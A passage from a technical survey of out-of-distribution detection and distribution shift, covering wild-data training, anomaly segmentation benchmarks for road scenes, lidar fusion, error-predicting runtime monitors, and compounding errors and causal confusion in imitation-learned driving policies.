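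Newer papers still disagree about whether a detector should ignore these shifts. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses the full-spectrum rule and finds that a version of ASH does best among methods that modify activations. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) instead treats ImageNet's corrupted and restyled images as shifts to detect, so a detector that ignored them would do badly. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* proposes identifying the kind of shift instead of giving a yes-or-no answer, since a noisy image and a new object call for different responses.

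### Learning from unlabelled deployment data

*Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Bai, Canal and colleagues, 2023) pursues both aims with "wild" data, the unlabelled images that a classifier receives after deployment. These are a mix of ID images, shifted images of known classes, and images of new classes.

An earlier method, WOODS, trains the network to flag as many wild images as possible while accepting about 95% of the labelled ID images and classifying them accurately. The resulting boundary lies close to the clean cat images, so noisy cat images tend to fall outside it. Training then lowers the noisy images' logits for every class, which makes the classifier less accurate on them.

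WOODS flags inputs with energy above 0. The newer method, SCONE, keeps that threshold but requires the ID images to have energy below a negative margin η, such as −10. If a noisy cat has features close to those of a clean cat, and the logits change gradually between them, the noisy cat will also have low energy and the right label. For two classes, under idealized conditions, this is guaranteed if

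η < −log 2 − Lδ/2

L limits how quickly the difference between the two logits can change with the features. In feature space, every shifted image must lie within distance δ of some ID image of the same class. With L = 4 and δ = 2, the margin must be below about −4.7. The guarantee is useful only for classification, because the two logits always sum to zero in the proof's setup. The energy therefore never exceeds −0.69, and a threshold of 0 would accept every image, including images of deer.

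The table gives detection results with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, noisy CIFAR-10 images as the harmless shift, and images of house numbers as the new classes.

| Method | Accuracy on noisy pictures | FPR95 on house numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, energy score | 75.1% | 35.6% |
| Ordinary training, Mahalanobis distance | 75.1% | 12.9% |
| IRM, energy score | 77.9% | 63.7% |
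| Outlier exposure on the wild data | 37.6% | 0.8% |
| WOODS | 52.8% | 2.1% |
| SCONE | 84.7% | 10.9% |

Outlier exposure did so badly on noisy pictures because it treated the whole wild mixture as outliers, including noisy pictures of known classes. SCONE was the most accurate on those pictures but accepted about five times as many house numbers as WOODS did. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, SCONE raised accuracy on noisy pictures from 44.5% to 65.3%, but FPR95 also rose from 10.5% to 27.1%. On CIFAR-10, enlarging the margin by changing η from −10 to −50 left accuracy the same but raised FPR95 to 19.2%.

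SCONE has to assume that the wild data contain the shifts that will occur later. When Bai and colleagues left the noisy pictures out of the wild data, SCONE's accuracy on them was 76.5%, about the same as WOODS's. The wild data also included house numbers, so the detection results don't show how well SCONE would flag a kind of object absent from those data. *Temp-SCONE* (2025) extends the method to deployment data that change over time.

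### Following a shift as it happens

Fog affects both known and new objects. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) simulated this by applying the same corruption to the ID and OOD images. Detectors that rely on statistics from the training data fell to an AUROC of about 0.5 on ImageNet. But known and new objects often remained separate in feature space, even though both groups had moved.

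Their method, DART, keeps one average feature vector for known objects and one for new objects. It uses MSP to divide the first batch into two groups, then updates both averages as more batches arrive. If a and b are an input's distances from the known and new averages, its score is b/(a + b). An input 2 units from the known average and 6 from the new one scores 0.75, and the score stays the same if fog moves the input and both averages by the same amount. DART averages the scores from several layers because noise and blur affect different layers. On the corrupted ImageNet images, its AUROC was at least 9 points higher than that of any other method tested.

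DART needs no labels or training data after deployment, but it assumes that known and new objects undergo the same shift and that the new objects cluster together. In the main tests, half of each batch consisted of new objects, far more than a car would normally encounter. If a batch contained only known objects, the method would still divide it in two and could include some of those objects in the average for new objects.

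### Separating content from style

Other detectors try to score an object's content separately from its style or background. They all need some assumption about which features are content, because the pixels alone don't show whether a difference matters.

*Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) defines content as an object's parts. A language model lists the visible parts of each known class, and a model trained on images and text locates them in the picture. For each part, the detector blurs the rest of the picture and compares the result with the part's name. It also checks how the parts fit together, since a cup can have parts that resemble those of a basket. On CUB, a benchmark of closely related bird species, the method reduced the false-positive rate by about 55%. This result measures sensitivity to small differences between objects more than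 tolerance of a change in style. The method depends on a correct list of parts and on finding them in the picture, which may be hardest in fog or darkness. It also seems poorly suited to classes such as "seashore", where the background is the content.

*A Contrastive Teacher-Student Framework for Novelty Detection under Style Shifts* (2025) uses a causal model in which images have core and style features, and only the core features determine whether an image is familiar. The method creates training examples by changing the style of known images without changing their label, and creates artificial novelties by altering their core features. It requires no domain labels, but someone has to choose style edits that preserve the label. Color changes, for instance, are harmless for cars but not for traffic lights. The method's guarantee also weakens as real novelties become less like the artificial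 ones, so it is best suited to near-OOD objects.

Methods that learn to separate content from style using several domains can fail in at least two ways. In experiments with colored digits, *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (2026) finds that matching distributions can leave the two entangled, so that changing the supposed content also changes the style. Adding a constraint that makes their effects on the image independent separated them more cleanly. *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification* (2026) adds that a feature may represent different things in different domains even when its distribution looks stable. For example, if a feature responds to wheels in photographs but to any round outline in sketches, a detector that treats it as content could accept a sketch of a clock as a car.

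## Novel objects and missed objects in vehicle perception

An image classifier gives a whole picture one label, so an OOD detector can give the picture one score. A frame from a vehicle's camera may show thirty cars, a few pedestrians and a mattress in the road. Because most of the frame is familiar, a single score would reveal little about the mattress. Vehicle software therefore has to score parts of the scene, such as objects, pixels or lidar points.

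### Scores for boxes

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a class and a confidence. It typically starts with about 1,000 candidate boxes, discards those below a confidence threshold and removes duplicates. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) applies the post-hoc scores from image classification to the remaining boxes. Each box has its own logits, so MSP and energy work as they do for whole images. Distance scores need a feature vector for each box, which the detectors Faster R-CNN and RT-DETR provide but YOLOv8 doesn't. VOS, which trains Faster R-CNN with virtual outliers, also scores each box by its energy.

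None of these scores can be computed for an object that the detector doesn't put a box around, and training makes such objects common. An object detector learns to put boxes around the known classes and to treat everything else as background. If the training photographs contain unlabeled mattresses, the detector is trained to treat them as background too. Mattresses are then in the training data even though they aren't a known class, and the network may have learned not to detect them.

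Montoya and colleagues measured how often an object detector draws no box in an OOD photograph, which leaves nothing for an OOD detection method to score. A Faster R-CNN trained on driving images drew no box in 59% of the OOD photographs from one collection and 45% from another. VOS reduced these figures only to 54% and 40%. The photographs came from general web collections, so the rates might be different on a road.

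### Test sets that reward missing the object

The standard benchmark for this task, introduced with VOS, counts every box on an ID image as correct and every box on an OOD image as wrong. It then computes AUROC and FPR95 from the boxes' scores. Suppose 100 photographs each show a camel, and the object detector draws a box in only 41 of them. If those 41 boxes all score as less familiar than the boxes on ID images, AUROC is a perfect 1, although the system has missed at least 59 camels, and more if some of the 41 boxes are not around a camel.

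The OOD photographs also contained known objects, as some ImageNet test sets do. Montoya and colleagues found people and dining tables, both known classes in one of the ID datasets. A correct box around a person therefore counted as a mistake. They removed such images by hand and added measures that use the true positions of the unknown objects. One is unknown recall, the share of unknown objects that the system both finds and flags as unknown.

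For near-OOD objects, such as a fox when "dog" is a known class, unknown recall was about 14%. For the detectors trained on driving images, whose OOD objects were the least similar to the known classes, it was about 3% with logit scores and 9% with feature scores. Near-OOD inputs are harder to flag in image classification, but here they are easier to find, probably because an object has to look somewhat like a known class to get a box. They are also more likely to get a known label. AUROC and FPR95 were nearly the same for near and far objects.

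A lower confidence threshold would keep more boxes for OOD scoring, including more false ones. Unknown recall and the related precision measure also depend on complete labels, because correctly flagging an unlabeled object does not count as a success.

### Scores for pixels

Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, so every visible object gets a score. MSP is easy to apply because the network has logits for each pixel. Nearest-neighbor scores are harder to use, because one image requires more than 10,000 searches for each layer, and each feature vector covers a patch of pixels that may belong to several classes. In *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019) replaced the search with a normalizing flow that models the density of the features.

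Fishyscapes tests networks trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of European street scenes with 19 classes. One of its datasets has cats, sofas and other objects pasted into Cityscapes images. Another uses objects collected from the web, with a new version planned every three months so that nobody can tune a method to them. The third, Lost & Found, consists of real photographs of small objects on roads and parking lots.

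The main metric is average precision (AP), which summarizes the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous. Random scores get an AP equal to the share of anomalous pixels, which is 0.3% on Lost & Found. Fishyscapes also reports FPR95, here the share of normal pixels flagged when a method detects 95% of the anomalous ones.

On Lost & Found, MSP had an AP of 1.8% and an FPR95 of 44.8%. The best version of the flow reached an AP of 78.9% on the web objects of March 2019. Its AP fell to 41.9% in June, after Blum and colleagues made the pasted objects blend in better, and was only 4.3% on Lost & Found. The smaller objects in Lost & Found explain part of the gap, but the drop between March and June suggests that the flow was partly detecting the pasting.

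Blum and colleagues also trained an extra class for outliers, using the "void" regions of Cityscapes, which lie outside the 19 classes, as examples. This raised AP on Lost & Found to 10.3%, but segmentation quality on ordinary Cityscapes images fell from 80.3% to 70.4%.

### SegmentMeIfYouCan

Void regions also make novelty hard to define, because a network has seen the objects in them during training. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) adds that the boundaries of known classes can be unclear, such as the one between cars and vans. Its benchmark therefore has two tracks. The anomaly track has 100 photographs with objects outside the Cityscapes classes that can appear anywhere in the scene. In the obstacle track, which has 327 photographs, a network must find anything on the road that a car can't drive over, whether or not its class is known.

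Pixel metrics favor large objects. If a scene contains a 10,000-pixel elephant and a 100-pixel brick, a method that finds only the elephant catches 99% of the anomalous pixels. Chan and colleagues therefore also count connected regions. An obstacle counts as found if its overlap with the flagged regions, divided by their combined area, exceeds a threshold. The combined area leaves out pixels that correctly cover other obstacles, so one flagged region may cover two neighboring objects without penalty. The score is

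F₁ = 2 × found / (2 × found + missed + false regions)

At a threshold of 0.5, the best method in 2021 found 211 of the 388 obstacles, missed 177 and flagged 158 false regions. Its F₁ was therefore 422/757, or 56%. MSP found 62 obstacles and flagged 1,503 false regions, for an F₁ of 6%. The table shows F₁ averaged over several thresholds.

| Method | Anomalies, AP | Anomalies, F₁ | Obstacles, AP | Obstacles, F₁ |
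|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 28.0% | 5.9% | 15.7% | 6.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 20.0% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 5.5% |
| Ensemble | 17.7% | 3.4% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| Reconstructing the image | 52.3% | 12.9% | 37.2% | 9.5% |
| Training on outliers | 85.5% | 34.5% | 85.1% | 54.2% |

Random scores would get an AP of about 14% on the anomaly track, so the ensemble was barely better than chance there. Training on outliers worked far better than any method taken directly from image classification. Outlier training had an FPR95 of only 0.8% on obstacles, but normal pixels outnumber obstacle pixels by more than 300 to 1, so it would still flag almost three normal pixels for every obstacle pixel it caught.

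Newer methods have raised these scores, mostly with large pretrained models. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports an AP of 92.8% and an FPR95 of 2.9% on the anomaly track without retraining or outlier data, compared with 85.5% and 15.0% for the best method of 2021. An earlier method, Maskomaly, does about as well on that track, so CLIP may contribute little to the result. On obstacles, the CLIP method beats Maskomaly by 4.7 points of AP but does not beat the best method trained on outliers. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports a 6.4-point gain on the anomaly track over Mask2Anomaly, the method it builds on.

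In *SAFe*, Delić, Runtas and colleagues (2026) report the best result so far on the obstacle track. They fit normalizing flows to features from DINOv3, a model pretrained without labels, and average the scores within segments drawn by another pretrained model, SAM3. Averaging gives an object's pixels the same score, which matters when counting regions. The flows model features of known classes instead of raw pixels, so they avoid some of the problems density models have with simple images.

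### Many frames of few scenes

Test sets made from video are less varied than their image counts suggest. The original Lost & Found test set has 1,203 images, but they show only 13 scenes and nine types of object. SegmentMeIfYouCan has fewer images but more variety, since each of its 100 anomaly photographs shows a different scene. Chan and colleagues still warn that it is far too small to represent every possible anomaly and can't be used to certify a system for the road.

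Correlation between frames also limits how much a vehicle gains from checking more of them. Ten consecutive frames show nearly the same view, so an object detector that misses a mattress in one will often miss it in the rest. If the detector missed the mattress in half of all frames and the misses were independent, it would miss all ten in a row only about once in 1,000 cases.

### Lidar and sensors that disagree

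Lidar measures the distance to many points around the vehicle, and a detector can assign an anomaly score to each point. Data from different sensors may lead to different conclusions about what is unusual. A camera-based method can flag a drawing on the road as an anomaly, while the lidar measures flat ground. Small debris may be obvious in the image but return only a few lidar points. Radar measures distance and speed well but shape poorly, so it may confirm that an object is present without showing what it is.

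*ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) combines lidar with eight cameras. It computes a feature vector for each lidar point, then uses relevant parts of the camera images to change that vector by at most 10% of its length. LIDO, an existing lidar method, scores the result. The cap is meant to stop a faulty camera from overruling the lidar, and the system still outperformed lidar alone when camera images were missing, corrupted or misaligned. The cap presumably also limits how much the cameras can help when the lidar has barely registered an object, and an object that returns no lidar points gets no score.

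On STU, a benchmark of real unexpected objects on roads, AP rose from 27.5% with the original LIDO to 35.7%, and FPR95 fell from 34.9% to 10.6%. The cameras account for 5.7 points of the 8.1-point gain in AP, and adapting the lidar model to the dataset accounts for the rest. The test had 1,960 scans with an average of 45 anomalous points each. Catching 95% of those points would still mean flagging about 10,500 normal points per scan, so only 0.4% of the flagged points would be anomalous.

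### Novelty and error

Finding everything unusual may be the wrong aim, because a car can also misread familiar objects. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives three examples of traffic signs that a European car might misread. A Chinese sign is outside the car's operational design domain, the conditions it was designed for. A rare European sign may appear in too few training images. The car's network may have failed to learn a third sign even though it was in the training data. An OOD detector is not designed to flag this third sign, because the sign is not new.

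Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a runtime monitor should predict the model's errors instead. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs it gets right:

D_f = {x : f(x) = the correct answer}

A perfect monitor would reject exactly the inputs outside D_f. D_f depends on the model, whereas all models trained on the same data share a training distribution. Judging inputs by D_f also avoids having to decide how much change makes an image OOD. When Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 images by a factor of two, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%. A monitor that rejected all the brightened images as shifted would discard four correct answers for every error it caught.

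They then simulated a perfect OOD detector, using the true ID and OOD labels, on 27 OOD datasets and two networks. Even when the OOD images were new classes, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors. The missed errors were all on ID images. It missed more under covariate shift and adversarial attack. They also ranked six real monitors by OOD detection and by the errors they caught, and the two rankings differed.

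The 7% would be much higher if new classes were rare. Suppose a classifier mislabels 5% of 10,000 familiar images. If the test set also contains 10,000 images of new classes, a perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of the 10,500 errors, or 95%. If it contains only 100 such images, the detector catches 100 of 600 errors, or 17%.

The argument is convincing for classifiers, which are always wrong about a new class. It needs care with object detectors, because their test labels cover only the known classes. If "mattress" isn't one of them, missing a mattress doesn't count as an error, though the car may still hit it. A monitor trained to predict labeled errors therefore can't replace a search for unknown obstacles.

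Authors also use "model scope" in different ways. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) puts an input outside the scope if it doesn't activate the internal features that the network normally relies on for its answer. A normal-looking picture of a runway can therefore be out of scope even when the network gives a confident answer.

### Three monitors for landing aircraft

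Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested monitors for a network that locates the runway during landing. They trained a small YOLOv5 object detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. They used different runways for the test because images of the same runway are too similar. The network made an error on 20.2% of the test images, by a strict standard for the position of the bounding box.

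One monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angles fall within the planned approach. Another flags images with unusual brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edges. The third compares the logits of each predicted box with those of correct training detections. The table gives the results as shares of all test images. The last column shows what rejecting the same number of images at random would catch on average, calculated as each monitor's total rejection rate multiplied by 20.2%.

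| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct answers rejected | Errors caught at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and angles | 4.6% | 15.9% | 4.1% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 15.0% | 3.9% |
| Logits | 4.0% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 8.2% |

Together, the monitors caught about half of the errors, but they were only slightly better than random rejection. Only the logit monitor was clearly selective. Dario and colleagues regard the monitors as complementary because their gains nearly add up, but monitors that rejected images independently at random would also catch mostly different errors. Checking the approach, though, enforces a design limit and isn't meant to predict errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good images for safety-critical systems.

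Corrupted images reversed the ranking of the monitors. With the mildest random noise, the network made errors on 31.9% of images, and the image-property monitor rejected 99.8% of all images. This caught every error but left almost no images to use for landing. With the strongest noise, the network failed on 81.6% of images, and the logit monitor caught only about one error in 17. The logit monitor examines predicted boxes, so it may have had nothing to check when the network drew no boxes. Every test image contains exactly one runway, so a rule that rejects images without a box would catch those failures. That rule would not work for pedestrians, because a street may contain any number of them, including none.

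### Predicting missed people

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained a monitor to recognize images in which an object detector misses a person. They ran YOLOv8 on 64,115 photographs of people from COCO and called an image unsafe if YOLOv8 missed at least one person. The monitor turns YOLOv8's internal features and those of DINO, an earlier version of DINOv3, into two vectors of 64 numbers each, and learns to make the angle between them small for safe images and large for unsafe ones.

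They set the threshold so that the monitor would reject 5% of safe images, then tested it on 2,693 new photographs. YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people in all the images and 84.5% of those in the images that the monitor accepted. With nearest neighbors, ViM or GRAM as the monitor, the figure for accepted images was at most 65.5%. These three methods had AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.55 for separating safe images from unsafe ones, compared with 0.93 for the new monitor. On familiar kinds of images, then, how unusual an image's features were barely predicted whether YOLOv8 had missed someone.

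The new monitor had an advantage in this comparison because it learned from labeled failures, while the OOD scores used only safe images. With the same labels, a monitor using only DINO's features reached 69.1%, and one using both sets of features but an ordinary output layer instead of the angle reached 83.7%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from combining labeled failures with both sets of features.

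The 84.5% figure leaves out people in rejected images, and the study doesn't report how many images the monitor rejected. Crowded images are the most likely to contain a missed person, and people in crowds are often small or partly hidden. The monitor might raise recall largely by rejecting crowded images, which would limit its use on busy streets.

The gains were smaller on unfamiliar images. In rain, snow and fog, recall rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. Averaged over six kinds of shift, including cartoons and sketches, it rose from 29.1% to 34.2%, while nearest neighbors reached 32.8%. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for novel domains as well, but its results contradict that figure.

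### Naming unknown objects

An open-vocabulary detector matches regions of an image to text, as CLIP does with whole images, so adding "mattress" to its list of names lets it look for mattresses without retraining. This addresses the problem of unlabeled background objects, provided the model learned about mattresses from its captioned training data.

Methods that compare images with text still need someone to think of the right name for an object. Delić and colleagues criticize VL4AD, an earlier road-anomaly method of this kind, for depending on a handmade dictionary of concepts. Rozumnyi and colleagues' test on mislabeled ImageNet pictures showed that a model may miss an object it can recognize if it isn't given the right name. The 2025 survey *Towards Open World Detection* still describes OOD detection as vital for flagging objects outside the training set.

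An object's name is also not enough for planning. A car can drive over an empty plastic bag but not a bag of cement, and "bag" fits both. A name isn't always necessary either, because a car can avoid a lump of debris that it can't identify.

SAFe uses SAM3 to find the normal parts of a scene, prompting it with "road", "sidewalk", "terrain", "vegetation" and "sky", and gives those areas the lowest anomaly score in the image. Choosing these five names is much easier than listing every possible obstacle. But SAM3 could label a tree stump on the road "vegetation", and SAFe would then fail to flag it. Tree stumps are among the obstacles in SegmentMeIfYouCan, where SAFe leads the obstacle track, so such mistakes can't be very common there. Still, a vehicle that relies on this method needs a separate check, such as lidar, for solid objects that look like part of the scenery.

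## Distribution shift in motion prediction and driving policies

A driving policy turns a vehicle's observations into steering and braking. Unlike an image classifier's predictions, these actions affect the next input. If the policy steers slightly too far left, the next camera frame shows the road from slightly too far left. Engineers often train such policies by imitation, using recorded observations as inputs and a human driver's actions as labels. The recordings mostly show the road from where a competent driver would be, so the policy's mistakes put the vehicle in positions with little training data. This shift can occur even on the same road and in the same weather as the recordings.

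### Compounding errors

Suppose a policy chooses the wrong action in a fraction ε of the states that the expert visits, and the task lasts T steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classic bound

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

J is the total cost of the drive, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step. If a mistake didn't affect later inputs, the extra cost would be at most Tε. The square appears because one early mistake can cause errors at every later step. Suppose a policy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making its first mistake at each step, and gets every step wrong after that. It would make about 4.9 errors on average in 100 steps and about 19 in 200, compared with 0.1 and 0.2 if it recovered immediately each time.

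Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), collects labels for the states that the policy itself reaches:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy drive and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states, and add the answers to the dataset.
4. Retrain on the whole dataset and repeat from step 2.

After enough rounds, at least one of the policies has an extra cost of roughly uTε or less, where ε is the lowest average error that any single policy could achieve on the states collected, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only linearly with T. But if one wrong action can put the car in a ditch, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than the original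 one. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, which deep networks generally don't have.

Recent theoretical results are worse for continuous actions, such as steering, than for discrete choices. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with T if the learner is limited to simple, smooth policies, even when the system damps small disturbances. If the system can be unstable, no method avoids exponential growth without interaction. For example, if each step multiplies a deviation by 1.05, an error of 1 cm becomes 1.3 m after 100 steps. With discrete actions, the growth is at most polynomial. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites a 2024 result that a different training loss can remove the adverse dependence on T in discrete problems, but explains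 that this result doesn't extend to continuous control.

### The brake light

A policy that looks nearly perfect on recorded data can still make compounding errors. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) imagine a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy trained on images that include the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on. A second policy, trained on the same images with the dashboard masked, has to learn to brake for the pedestrian ahead, and it drives better.

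Suppose a recording of 1,000 frames contains five braking episodes of 20 frames each, and the light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. A policy that copies the light is wrong only in the first frame of each episode and the first frame after it, so it makes 10 errors and has 99% accuracy. On the road, the policy starts without braking, so the light stays off and the policy never brakes.

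The light is hypothetical, but a vehicle's recent motion provides the same information. De Haan and colleagues cite a 2019 test by Dequan Wang and others, who trained policies in the video game GTA V with and without the car's past positions. Including past positions improved predictions on held-out recordings (perplexity fell from 0.989 to 0.834; lower is better). But the average number of collisions rose from 3.38 to 6.49, and the number of interventions from 1.30 to 2.94. These counts varied widely, especially for collisions.

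### Finding causes by intervening

As a remedy, De Haan and colleagues first train one network with random subsets of its input variables masked, so that it contains a policy for every subset. They then look for the right subset by either asking an expert what to do in the states where the masked policies disagree most, or running the policies and comparing their total rewards. A linear regression estimates how much each variable helps or hurts, so they don't have to test every subset.

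Invariant causal prediction relies on environments that happen to differ in a useful way, but running a driving policy can create those differences. For example, an engineer can cover the brake light and see whether the car still stops for a pedestrian. A fixed set of photographs doesn't allow such experiments, because it contains only the combinations of features that someone photographed, and a classifier's predictions don't add new ones. On public roads, testing a wrong hypothesis could injure someone, so most of these experiments have to take place in simulation.

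On two simple control tasks, letting the policies act identified the true causes within tens of episodes. This also helped on three Atari games with the previous action printed on the screen, though asking the expert did not help there. De Haan and colleagues didn't test the remedy on driving. The remedy also needs inputs that are already separated into meaningful variables, which is hard to do with street scenes.

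Later methods need less interaction. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) assumes that the previous action is the misleading variable and trains entirely on recordings. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) vary only the system's starting state, but they demonstrate this on just two small control problems. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), each form of the problem has so far needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that any of these fixes works for another form.

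That paper also notes a dispute over whether the cause is causal confusion or covariate shift driven by feedback. Both explanations fit the brake light example, because the policy uses the wrong variable and also repeatedly ends up in a situation that is rare in the recordings, with a pedestrian close ahead and the light still off. DAgger helps in either case because it adds the expert's action for that situation, but it is expensive.

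### Planning with an ensemble

If expert labels are expensive, a policy could ask for them only when it is uncertain. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, trained several models to estimate how likely a human driver would be to follow a given plan. Their method, robust imitative planning (RIP), chooses the plan whose lowest score from any model is highest:

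best plan = argmax_y min_k log q_k(y | x)

Here q_k(y | x) is the likelihood that model k assigns to plan y in scene x. Suppose three models assign log-likelihoods of −1, −1 and −10 to cutting across the island of a roundabout, and −5 each to driving around it. Averaging favors cutting across (−4 against −5), but the worst-case rule favors driving around (−5 against −10).

Filos and colleagues trained policies in one town of CARLA, a driving simulator, and tested them on CARNOVEL, a set of road layouts that the town doesn't have. The table gives the share of drives completed without an infraction.

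| Road layout | One model | RIP, average | RIP, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual turns | 74% | 84% | 87% |
| Hills | 70% | 98% | 88% |
| Roundabouts | 20% | 38% | 42% |

The ensemble helps, but the policy still fails on most roundabouts. The choice between the two rules matters less than having several models. Disagreement between the models also helped predict crashes four seconds ahead. A variant called AdaRIP queries the expert when disagreement is high and learns from the answer.

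### Forecasts in new cities

RIP's uncertainty estimates were much less informative on real traffic. *Shifts* (2021) includes 600,000 ten-second scenes recorded by Yandex's self-driving cars, and the task is to predict where vehicles will go in the last five seconds. The training scenes come from Moscow in dry weather, and the shifted test scenes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, with rain and snow included. A single behavioral-cloning model predicted up to five paths per vehicle, and the error of the best one was 31% higher on the shifted scenes. But RIP's uncertainty detected the shift with an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.53.

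One likely reason is that the future is uncertain in every city. A car approaching a junction in Moscow may turn either way, so an uncertain forecast doesn't show that the city is new. The CARNOVEL test was also different, since it concerned crashes, not whether a scene came from a new place.

In *Forecasting the Past*, De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026) raised the AUROC on *Shifts* to 0.71, compared with 0.57 for the best earlier method in their comparison. They split the observed five seconds in half and train a small extra network to predict the second half from the first. Since the second half has already happened, the detector can compute the prediction loss immediately. The score is the size of the loss's gradient at the network's last layer, which measures how strongly the internal representation would have to change to fit what happened. Using the loss itself as the score gave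 an AUROC of only 0.51.

### Deleting road users that shouldn't matter

Forecasts can also depend on irrelevant traffic. Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Agents*, asked five people per scene to mark every road user that might influence the driver of a Waymo vehicle. The researchers counted a road user as causal if any of the five had marked it, and on average only 13% were causal. They then deleted all the others and repeated the forecast of the vehicle's own path.

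For one model, MultiPath++, the average error rose only from 0.376 m to 0.395 m, because many forecasts improved while others got worse. The average absolute change per scene was much larger, at 0.141 m, or 38% of the original error. Across all the models, this percentage ranged from 25% to 38%.

These figures reflect more than reliance on spurious features, because deleting 87% of the traffic leaves an unusually empty scene, which is itself a distribution shift. When Roelofs and colleagues deleted only as many non-causal road users as there were causal ones, the average change fell from 0.131 m to 0.051 m. The average change from deleting the causal ones was 0.145 m, so the models distinguished the two groups to some extent. Some forecasts also broke the rules of the road after the deletions. The models may have been using other vehicles instead of the map to work out where the road went,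 such as a row of parked cars, which is reasonable evidence of a road's edge but shouldn't be needed by a model that has a map.

For another version of MultiPath++, randomly removing stationary road users during training lowered the absolute change from 0.226 m to 0.183 m and made its ordinary forecasts more accurate. More training data also helped.

### End-to-end and vision-language-action policies

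Many newer systems replace the separate prediction and planning stages with one network that turns sensor data into a driving plan. Vision-language-action (VLA) models are networks of this kind built on a model pretrained on images and text. Broad pretraining greatly improved the performance of image classifiers under distribution shift, so it might help driving models too.

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested seven learned driving models in CARLA on 100 pairs of routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a single change, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. The models' success rates were on average 22.8% lower on the changed routes than on the unchanged ones. The success rate of SimLingo, a VLA model, fell from 79.3% to 55.0%.

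Driving policies can fail under distribution shift even without perception errors. PlanT 2.0 receives the true positions of objects from the simulator, yet its success rate fell from 85.0% to 58.0%. It depended on traffic cones at construction sites, and its score dropped from 100 to 0 when Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the cones but left the large warning sign. All four of the strongest models drove into a wall across the road, including TransFuser++, which has lidar.

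The drop in those four models' performance depended heavily on the type of change. A combined measure of driving quality and success fell by 54% when the situation called for unfamiliar behavior, such as waiting at a fully blocked road. It fell by 34% when the models had to steer around unfamiliar obstacles, but by only 7% when they had to slow down or stop for something that looked unfamiliar. A rule-based planner succeeded on 95% of the changed routes, but its designers had extended it to handle them, so this mainly shows that the routes are solvable. Simulated failures may also differ from those on real roads.

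Ordinary tests can miss such failures. An open-loop test compares a model's planned path with a recorded one, while in a closed-loop test the model drives and the simulator responds. In *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, He, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the camera image from a driving VLA model, leaving only text about the car's state and its last three seconds of motion. The open-loop error rose by 7.1%, from 0.311 m to 0.333 m, while the closed-loop safety score fell by 14.6%. As in the GTA V test, past motion is enough to predict a recorded driver's path well.

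The closed-loop result is harder to interpret because the model collided in 76.6% of the scenarios even when it had the image, and shuffling large blocks of the image raised its safety score by 8%. The study also covers only one model.

VLA models for robot arms have similar weaknesses. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) finds that they are most sensitive to the camera's viewpoint and the robot's starting position, and that they seem to rely less on the written instruction than expected. *RobustVLA* (2025) reports that making models robust to visual disturbances did not make them more robust to other kinds, such as disturbed actions.

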